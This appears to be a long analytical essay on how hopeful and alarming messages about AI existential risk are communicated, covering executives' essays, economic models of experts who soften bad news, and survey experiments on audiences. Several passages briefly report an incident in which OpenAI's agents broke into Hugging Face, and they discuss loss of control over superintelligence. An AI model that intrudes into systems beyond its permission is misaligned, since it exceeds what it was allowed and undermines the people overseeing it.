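Altman's essay is harder to classify. The good outcome it describes depends on solving the alignment problem, by which he means guaranteeing that AI systems do what people collectively want over the long term. The essay therefore combines a hopeful story with a policy, but he doesn't discuss what should happen if nobody solves the problem, and most of the essay describes a smooth rise in wealth and knowledge. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our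 AI overlords?* (2026), which puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000, summarises its thesis as "all upside". That is a little unfair, since Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but a hurried reader could easily miss that his optimism depends on solving alignment.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei explains why he and his company usually say little about AI's benefits. He argues that market forces will bring most of the benefits anyway, while people's actions can greatly change the risks. He also worries that a company's praise for its own technology looks like propaganda. He still describes the benefits in the essay to motivate people to work on the risks, because he thinks fear is not enough and "we need hope as well".

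Amodei's 2026 essay resembles the treaty story. He rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. But he is fatalistic about stopping or substantially slowing AI, calling the idea "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the bleakest forecast, but they also say a worldwide ban would prevent the disaster. Their story is the treaty story with a much higher chance of catastrophe and a much stricter treaty. None of the five texts presents a danger without offering something to do about it. This fits Eliaz and Spiegler's model, but five famous texts are a small and unrepresentative sample. People also tend to write manifestos to get someone to act, so they would probably include a policy even if readers had no preference for hopeful stories.

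### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

A much larger collection of arguments comes from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an American series of long interviews. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed 493 episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. They used several AI models to extract each guest's conclusions about the effects of AI and the premises behind them, including some the guest left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

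The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. They then looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a clash that would remain even if the speakers resolved their other clashes.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
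|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides disagree mostly about causes and predictions, and much less about current facts or values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe gives people no second chance.

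LeCun's argument closely resembles the engineers' story. The other leading optimistic arguments on the podcast are also reassuring. One is that no credible path leads to superintelligence in the near future. Another is that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals because people design it. If these guests are typical, premise 5 is right that prominent optimists tend to play down the danger, though the optimists may be correct to do so. But pessimistic conclusions about existential risk outnumbered optimistic ones on the podcast, and the guests may not be typical because the host chose them.

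Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Evidence about AI is most ambiguous on forecasts and causes, and Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when evidence was ambiguous. Honest people would also be most likely to disagree about forecasts and causes, so the pattern fits both wishful thinking and honest disagreement.

### Alarm from people with something to sell

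AI companies do not mainly supply comfort, since their leaders spent the summer of 2026 discussing how to slow down. According to Philstar (2026), Anthropic concluded in a June report that a worldwide slowdown of the most advanced AI development would "likely be a good thing". In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Notebookcheck, they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

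OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the petition as companies. Semafor reports that Altman described the break-in by OpenAI's agents as "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", and that OpenAI had stopped training the model responsible. Altman's tone in his essay a year earlier was very different.

Amodei's position also changed, but less than it first appears. He had objected that nobody could enforce a slowdown, and the petition asks for help to make one possible. In Eliaz and Spiegler's terms, he went from treating the race as something no action could affect to asking for an action that might affect it.

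Views within the industry differed. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued that superintelligence shouldn't belong to only a few institutions and said he was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), in the week before the petition Nvidia and other large technology companies urged American policymakers not to ban open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify.

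Some politicians told even more alarming stories. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement in a speech on 30 November. The American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligent AI, and in early December he called AI a national emergency. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival.

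Burnham and Sanders each offered a remedy for the danger, as a politician in Eliaz and Spiegler's model would. They may also have been responding to voters, since most Americans already want AI development to slow down. *Qiushi*, by contrast, is a party journal and doesn't have to attract readers by making them hopeful. Its editors may have wanted to prepare officials for stricter rules or encourage foreign rivals to slow down, or they may simply have believed the warning.

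### Different motives for the same words

A chief executive who tells an audience that AI will go well if companies are careful may want to please the audience, sell a product, avoid regulation or gain an advantage over a rival. He may also believe what he says. These reasons would lead him to act differently in other situations, so his behaviour there can sometimes help distinguish them.

Someone who mainly wants to avoid regulation should become more reassuring when new laws seem likely, and Andreessen's timing fits this. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He was trying to influence policy, and making readers feel good was at most a means to that end. However, someone who sincerely thought the proposed rules would do great harm would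 have published at the same time.

Andreessen attributes some warnings about AI to self-interest. He divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from rules that keep out competitors. The names come from Prohibition in America, which religious reformers supported and smugglers profited from. In his view, the heads of large AI companies are Bootleggers if they want rules that new companies can't afford to follow. By the same reasoning, an investor in new companies has a financial interest in opposing such rules. Andreessen accepts that both groups' arguments deserve an answer, whatever their motives.

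He also advises readers to watch what worried AI developers do and ignore what they say, since they keep building the technology they say they fear. But their behaviour may be consistent with real fear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company feels able to slow down alone. Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if everyone races, 9% if it alone slows down, and 2% if everyone slows down. Slowing down alone would reduce the danger by one percentage point and might ruin the company. So it could keep racing while sincerely asking governments to slow everyone down. A company that was lying about its fears might do the same, so this behaviour doesn't show whether a company's fears are real.

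A better way to test whether a speaker wants to hold back rivals is to check whether he supports rules that would hurt his own company as much as others. Amodei favours limits on chip exports, which mainly restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also supports transparency laws that apply to Anthropic as well. A worldwide slowdown would restrict every leading developer but might suit a company that was already ahead.

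It is difficult to test whether a story about AI is motivated by selling, because both hope and alarm can sell. A warning that a system could threaten humanity also advertises how powerful it is. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* reports that Altman and Amodei withdrew their warnings of mass layoffs while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That looks like an attempt to calm investors and customers, but it doesn't easily explain why both men backed a petition about slowing AI in the year planned for those share sales. Investors may dislike warnings about jobs more than warnings about catastrophe, because warnings about jobs could turn the public against a product investors expect to profit from soon. Or the two men may have changed their minds as they saw more evidence.

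People who share a commercial interest don't always say the same thing. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July petition, while Zuckerberg rejected calls to slow down. Both men benefit when Meta succeeds, so Meta's interests alone can't explain both positions.

The best available evidence that officials understate their worries comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It reports that the Trump administration publicly championed deregulation while officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. If so, they expressed less worry in public than in private, which is the kind of gap premise 5 predicts. But the private worry was about cyberattacks, and Axios attributes the public position to the race against China. The public also favours slower development, so officials who wanted to please it would have had more reason to reveal their worries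 than to hide them.

Hope could also affect what the public hears even when no one is trying to please the public. In Bénabou's model of groups, people who depend on a risky project may come to believe that it is safe. An executive who had persuaded himself of this would reassure the public sincerely. His private messages would be as cheerful as his speeches, whereas an executive who was only telling the public what it wanted to hear would sound more worried in private. Internal documents could therefore help distinguish the two, although an executive who expected those documents to become public might hide his worries there too.

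## When experts soften a warning

Companies and politicians may reassure people for their own benefit, but even an expert who wants only what is best for her listeners may say less than she knows. For example, a central bank may find a problem in the financial system and expect to contain it. Telling the public would make people worry about something that will probably never affect them, so the bank may do best to stay silent.

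### Whether silence would be kind

The bank's silence is kind only if it can contain the problem, if people could do little with the news, and if their fear would serve no purpose. Some problems with AI fit this description. If a company finds a fault in a new model before release and can repair it within days, it spares people some pointless worry by announcing the fault after the repair.

The comparison with a central bank fits poorly when the risk is losing control of much more capable AI systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was the senior researcher who gave the one in ten warning in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A central bank with no plan for a crisis could not justify its silence by saying that it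 had the crisis under control.

A single citizen can do almost nothing about AI, but millions of citizens can change what their government does, and a minister or a company's board can act without them. Experts who keep quiet in public to spare individuals worry also make it less likely that those who could act together or from positions of power will hear the warning.

It is harder to say whether the fear would be needless. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the worry will look wasted afterwards, but people whose houses never burn down don't usually regret having bought fire insurance. Silence would also spare Americans little fear, since most already tell pollsters they are worried.

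### The doctor who tells only good news

An expert may be unable to stay silent even when silence would be kind. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much a policymaker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect how she feels. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, explain their model using the example of a doctor and a patient waiting for an operation.

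The doctor knows whether the operation is low-risk or high-risk, and can prove it. The patient thinks the two are equally likely. She will have the operation either way, so the news affects only how she feels while she waits. The doctor wants whatever is best for her.

Some patients want to know and others would rather not. For a patient who would rather not, the utility of the wait is

ap − b(p − ½)²

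where p is the probability she gives to a low-risk operation, a measures how much she enjoys a good prospect, and b measures how much she prefers to stay uncertain. For a patient who wants to know, the minus sign becomes a plus.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and the patient would rather not know. If she stays at ½, her utility is 0.50. Good news raises it to 0.75 and bad news lowers it to −0.25, for an average of 0.25. She would therefore be better off with a doctor who never told her anything.

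A kind doctor can't be that doctor. When the operation is low-risk, he can raise her utility from 0.50 to 0.75 by telling her, so he does. She knows he would, so if he says nothing she concludes that the operation is high-risk, and her utility falls to −0.25 anyway. Barigozzi and Levaggi call this the "no news is bad news" effect. The doctor ends up telling every patient everything. (He could keep quiet if b were more than twice a, because then even good news would make her feel worse.)

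An AI company that publishes only its reassuring test results has the same difficulty. If it usually announces a good result within a week, and outsiders know that it ran a test three weeks ago and has announced nothing since, they will guess that the result was bad.

### An expert who may not know

The doctor's silence reveals bad news because the patient is sure that the doctor knows the answer. In *Emotional Agency* (2006), Kőszegi considers an expert who sometimes doesn't know. The expert can show people a test result but can't prove that he doesn't have one, so he can hide bad news by pretending not to know.

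Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an 80% chance that an expert knows whether it is. If he knows that the system is safe, he says so. If he knows that it is dangerous, he says that nobody can tell yet, which is also what he says when he doesn't know. In 1,000 such cases, he will say that the system is safe 720 times, hide bad news 80 times, and not know 200 times. The system will be dangerous in 20 of those 200 cases. So when she hears "nobody can tell yet", the chance that the system is dangerous is 100 out of 280, or about 36%.

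| Chance that the expert knows | Her estimate of the danger after "nobody can tell yet" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% |

The expert can therefore still spare a listener who knows his motive some of the worry. When the system is dangerous, she puts the risk at 36% instead of 100%. But when he is honestly ignorant, her estimate rises from 10% to 36% for no good reason. Over all 1,000 cases, her estimates average exactly 10%.

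A trusting listener would not do this arithmetic. Her estimate would stay at 10% when the expert said nobody could tell and drop to zero when he said the system was safe, so her estimates would average 2.8%. Premise 5 requires that kind experts leave the public too optimistic about AI, which can happen only if the public doesn't realize the experts are being kind. Americans distrust the heads of AI companies and may discount what they say, but they may not think to discount what a university scientist says.

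### Soothing advice

Experts on AI can often offer only their judgment, with no test result to prove it. Kőszegi shows that in this case a listener learns essentially nothing except which action the expert recommends. If the expert could recommend the same action cheerfully or gloomily, he would always do it cheerfully, and listeners would soon learn nothing from his tone.

Suppose the chance that an AI system causes a serious accident is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, and only the expert knows the figure. Precautions are worth taking if it is above 10%. If he cares only about accidents, he says "carry on" below 10% and "take precautions" above it. Now suppose he also cares how his listener feels, and the figure is 11%. Precautions are barely worth taking and "carry on" is much nicer to hear, so he says "carry on". He does the same for any figure up to, say, 14%, above which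 the extra risk outweighs the comfort.

| What the expert cares about | Average risk when he says "carry on" | Average risk when he says "take precautions" |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents only | 5% | 15% |
| Accidents and feelings | 7% | 17% |

A listener who understands this will find both messages more frightening than before. Her average estimate is still 10%, so she is no calmer, and in a fifth of all cases she fails to take precautions she should have taken. Kőszegi concludes that strong feelings have "a self-defeating aspect", because the more these feelings matter to the expert, the worse his advice becomes. A listener who simply believed the expert would feel better, with an average estimate of 8%, but she would miss the same precautions.

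A kind expert's advice becomes almost perfect if a mistake would do enormous harm. If he can prove what he knows, he may publish good news, hide middling news, and reveal very bad news so that people act on it. An AI researcher with this motive should therefore be frank with a minister about a catastrophe the minister could help prevent, though he might keep quiet if he thought nothing would help. So kindness is a poor explanation for understating a preventable catastrophe to officials.

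Experts can also agree in advance to warn all the time. Kőszegi suggests that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, an informative terrorism alert would have caused so much fear that American officials would have issued one far too rarely. The Department of Homeland Security instead kept its alert level high even when it had little sign of danger. The 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority works similarly. Experts don't have to decide each time whether to frighten people, but people can't learn from the statement whether the danger has recently grown.

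### What AI researchers hold back

A researcher who privately expects a 10% chance of extinction can soften that view by giving a lower probability, by describing a milder disaster, or by talking about something else. People in the field have reported all three.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has often put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, records him saying in 2024 that he actually thought it was more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. If their opinions had changed his mind, 10 to 20% would be his sincere view and he would not have softened it. The word "actually" suggests that their opinions changed his public figure more than his private one. In either case he was deferring to other people's judgment, and he did not mention the audience's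 feelings.

A participant in a 2021 survey of people working on AI risk described similar pressure in a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The participant felt odd giving their true estimate of 65% when reputable colleagues would probably say 10%, but did so because they believed the survey was anonymous. Someone who says 65% when everyone else says 10% risks looking foolish. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that an expert who wants to seem well informed will typically not report exactly what he has learned, even if nobody's feelings are involved.

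Dario Amodei's best-known estimate is vague about the outcome. According to Axios, he sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The number is high, but a listener can't tell whether he means mass unemployment or the death of everyone she knows.

The strongest claim about leaving the subject out comes from a 2023 forum post by Leahy and Gabe (Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur and not the economist John Leahy, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour). They write that many people in AI safety privately think all progress toward human-level AI should already have stopped, and that there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies if it continues. Leahy and Gabe accuse these people of lying when they campaign in public for modest rules, which they do because they expect politicians to stop listening to anyone who sounds extreme.

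Several readers objected. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is all the legislature will pass. Another, commenting on the same post on a different forum (*Lying is cowardice not strategy*), called it misleading and needlessly adversarial, but admitted to being friendly with many of the people it criticised. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant agrees that people who don't state their beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but says they became more sympathetic to those who work with the government after moving to Washington.

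Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher and the post's most prominent target, also shows why it matters what a person leaves out. Leahy and Gabe wrote that "the loudest silence" came from him, but in the same year he publicly gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He had been open about the danger but silent on whether to stop. He kept speaking about the danger after he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

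These accounts show that some experts understate their views, but nobody has counted how many. Leahy and Gabe were campaigning for a halt, which gave them a motive to believe that others secretly agreed with them. Many AI researchers who never mention extinction may not expect it. Experts who hold back mostly say they want to keep their credibility or influence. According to Premise 5, speakers give audiences what they prefer. That may be true here, but these speakers seem to think that officials prefer people who sound reasonable, not necessarily people who offer hope.

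### The argument for plain speech

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks such caution backfires. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published by MIRI, the research institute where he works, he describes a dinner with an elected official. He urged the other guests to say what really worried them, and the boldest answer was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official, who was already thinking about a worse disaster, replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years.

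Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they were not. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded that it had still been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what it was for. He quotes J. D. Vance, who said that AI regulation would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares thinks that when people who say they expect everyone to die propose annual reports, listeners notice the mismatch and find it "fishy".

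In Kőszegi's model, the listener knows that the expert hides bad news out of kindness, so she becomes more worried than the words alone would make her. But politicians who sensed that supporters of AI regulation were hiding something guessed that the motive was commercial, and became less worried. If a listener is wrong about what the speaker wants, discounting what she hears can leave her further from the truth than taking it at face value.

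Soares also objects to the argument that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is really small. In a comment on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, the same essay posted on another forum, he says that hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the chance is that small, and that the argument does a lot of damage. It may persuade a sceptic, but it gives the sceptic a false idea of what the experts believe.

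Soares's evidence that frankness works comes mostly from advance readers of his book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. He admits that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not endorse it publicly. His friend grants that the endorsements were surprising but notes that courage in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. The endorsements are also a poor guide to how voters react to alarming messages, and researchers can measure those reactions directly.

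### The argument for restraint

Some experts keep quiet about probabilities because they don't think they have any worth quoting. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when the head of a team at Anthropic says 10%, the public assumes this is an expert estimate. But no field has a record of successfully predicting such events. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI. He replied, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

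Axios adds that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would a 10% chance of an aeroplane crashing. An expert who refuses to give a figure may therefore be trying not to mislead anyone, but she will sound just like the expert in Kőszegi's model who pretends not to know. She could avoid this by giving a range as wide as Legg's and explaining why it is so wide.

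Even people who are very alarmed about AI have doubts about expressing the risk as a single number. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, warns that someone may give a high probability of catastrophe because they think people can't prevent it, or because they think people could but won't. If the public mistakes the second view for the first, it may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster. Giving two probabilities, one with a treaty and one without, would make the difference clear.

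False alarms can also damage experts' credibility. Suppose scientists warn of ten separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of coming true. Even if those odds are exactly right, about nine of the warnings will look mistaken afterwards, and the public may ignore the eleventh. Exaggeration makes this worse. Amodei thinks something similar happened with AI in 2023 and 2024, when some of the least sensible people warning about it became the most prominent. He thinks their quasi-religious language and their calls for extreme action without the evidence to justify it caused a backlash, which left politicians more interested in AI's opportunities just as the danger was getting closer. He wants people to discuss the risks in a sober tone and with evidence, which they can do without stating a lower probability than they believe.

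### How often people panic

Officials who withhold bad news often say they want to prevent panic. Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied how people behave in disasters, and Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, found that panic in the sense of blind flight without regard for others is rare. Lee Clarke reached the same conclusion after reviewing five decades of this research in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). In fires, floods and earthquakes, people seldom lose control and often help strangers. Most of those who escaped from the World Trade Center in 2001 walked down the stairs in good order.

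People sometimes react more strongly than officials intend. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and roughly 144,000 people left the area. But they had heard contradictory statements for days and no longer knew whom to believe, so leaving for a week was a reasonable precaution.

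Fear can damage an economy even when nobody panics. Kőszegi cites an estimate that the SARS outbreak of 2003 cost the Canadian economy more than £1 billion, and he believes fear caused much of the damage. In a bank run, each depositor acts sensibly by withdrawing her money, but together the depositors ruin the bank. This gives the central bank a better reason to stay silent than sparing people's feelings. People who fear AI have no obvious equivalent to withdrawing their deposits.

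Axios described the reaction to the warnings of September 2026 as "an online panic". Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, but people mainly argued about it. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Security experts told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight. Senator Sanders arranged a briefing for his colleagues. None of this resembles what Quarantelli meant by panic. However, disaster research deals mostly with emergencies that last hours or days, and it provides little evidence about how years of dread would affect people.

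A frightened government could do more harm than a frightened public. Some AI researchers have hesitated to say how soon they expect very powerful systems, in case officials respond by racing to build them first. Soares describes an interview with Vance, by then vice president, who had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. The interviewer asked whether the American government could pause if that began to happen, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares was encouraged that Vance was taking the question seriously, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance seemed intent on a suicidal race.

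## What warnings and hopeful messages do to audiences

Experts who soften their warnings about AI often assume that blunt ones would drive listeners away. The argument from hope gives this assumption some support, because if people bias their beliefs toward good outcomes, they should resist messages that make those outcomes seem less likely. Researchers have tested this by giving people frightening or hopeful messages and measuring the effects.

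A listener may come to think a catastrophe is more likely (belief) or feel worse about it (worry). She may also want stricter rules (policy support) or do something, such as sign a petition (action). These responses don't always go together. *Effective AI Outreach* cites an American survey in which 22% of people thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life.

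### Why a frightening message might fail

In *Fear as a Policy Instrument* (2003), Andrew Caplin applies the economics of anticipation to health campaigns. A health authority can frighten people into protecting themselves, but they can also relieve their fear by not thinking about the danger.

Suppose a warning about a disease causes a woman some distress. She can live with the distress. She can take a precaution, which takes 2 units of time and trouble and removes part of the distress. Or she can put the disease out of her mind, which takes 5 units of effort and removes all of it. For simplicity, the example leaves out the harm from the disease itself.

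| Share of her distress that the precaution removes | Distress at which she takes the precaution |
|---|---|
| 90% | Between 2.2 and 30 |
| 50% | Between 4 and 6 |
| 20% | Never |

If her distress is below these ranges, the precaution isn't worth the trouble, and if it is above them, she would rather forget the disease. Frightening her more therefore helps only up to a point, and she reaches that point sooner if she has little faith in the precaution. A citizen who signs a petition about AI hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe, so signing should relieve little of her distress unless she takes comfort in acting with others.

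The communication researcher Kim Witte reached a similar conclusion in 1992. In her account, people who hear about a threat first judge how serious it is and whether it could affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, for example by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever warned them.

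Tannenbaum and co-authors (2015) pooled 127 papers on frightening messages, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired.

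So adding a remedy makes a warning more effective, as Witte expected, but warnings without one still helped a little on average. A later meta-analysis, covering 19,736 people, found that warnings had more influence when people were told that the recommended action works, while telling them that they were capable of taking it made no difference. If the same is true of warnings about AI, evidence that inspectors could catch dangerous projects should strengthen a warning more than a reminder that anyone can write to a legislator.

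Most of this research is about health, where people can usually protect themselves, for example by getting vaccinated, so the results may not carry over to AI.

### Warnings about AI change beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read either five news headlines with short introductions or no headlines. Those who read headlines were randomly assigned to ones that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or praised its benefits.

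People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now, as some critics claim, and found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms as well. In the second, the headlines made present harms seem less serious by 0.42 points out of ten, but the larger third experiment did not replicate this effect. Participants always thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism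 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions could still be distracted. An agency with a fixed budget may neglect one danger to study another, even if the public cares about both.

Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as changes in concern, but they asked participants what AI could do, how likely various harms were and how much those harms would matter. The experiments therefore measure belief, and participants who gave higher ratings may not have felt any worse.

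Their results show that people don't simply reject warnings, which is consistent with Caplin and Leahy's 2019 formula. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk, but a woman prone to wishful thinking believes the risk is 3.9%. If a warning doubles the odds that the evidence supports, it also doubles her odds, raising her estimate to 7.6%. She is still too optimistic, but she has responded to the warning like anyone else.

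If people instead distort each new piece of evidence, the same strength of wishful thinking would lead her to multiply the warning's effect on the odds by 0.37. A warning that should double her odds would then cut them by about a quarter, leaving her calmer than before. Hoes and Gilardi's participants moved toward the warning, which counts against such strong distortion. But if the distortion were as weak as in laboratory experiments on wishful thinking, the same warning would still raise her odds by about 70%. To detect a bias that small, researchers would have to compare warnings with reassurances of equal evidential strength.

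### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report an effect that looks much larger. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

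That makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range from 40–60%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| How much people had already heard about the risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
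| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This looks like ordinary learning, since more of the arguments would be new to people who had heard the least about the subject. But the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have raised their estimates to agree with the speaker. Soares also co-wrote the study. Most importantly, people who choose to attend a talk about why everyone may die probably don't tend to avoid bad news. They already put the risk at around 50%, so their responses are weak evidence of how a reluctant audience would respond.

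### Disbelief without fear

People may reject a warning because they have seen too little evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which Americans reacted to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to people in both groups.

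If dread were the main obstacle to belief, the more frightening second script should have done worse. But it offered clearer evidence, which should leave less room for wishful thinking. It also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped. The focus groups were not a randomised experiment, so they can't show which change mattered.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* lists reasons Americans gave for rejecting the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Many thought other problems deserved more attention, 23.4% didn't accept that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% said people would keep AI under control. Fear is not among these reasons, but someone who found the idea of extinction unbearable might also say that other problems deserved more attention.

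### More support for rules, but no more signatures

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether hopeful and gloomy stories affect policy support and action. In late 2024, they gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either no statement or one by an invented politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The optimistic politician expected new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Each statement combined a story with a policy, as in Eliaz and Spiegler's model, but none was about extinction.

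Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The statements changed these shares as follows.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene, in points | Willing to sign a petition, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement changed policy support more than the optimistic one did. If people were mainly protecting their hopes, we might expect the optimistic statement to have had the larger effect, though the two may not have been equally persuasive. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI, so it seems to have reassured them.

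People who expect AI to go well would understandably see less need for a petition. The effect of the balanced statement is more puzzling, because it made people want more intervention but also made them less willing to sign. The drop in willingness came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI beforehand. They may have felt that a petition wasn't justified on a question with good arguments on both sides.

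Even willingness to sign is a poor guide to action. Across all groups, about 43% of people said they would sign, but only around 3% did when they received a link at the end of the survey. The effects on policy support had faded when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again two months later. They found no difference between those who had read different statements.

In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that participants supported all six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A politician who wants safety rules may therefore not need to persuade voters that AI could kill them, but voters she hasn't persuaded may support only the rules that make sense for smaller dangers.

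### Why extinction comes last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They tested 18 messages about AI on six themes by showing 1,063 Americans sets of four and asking them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst.

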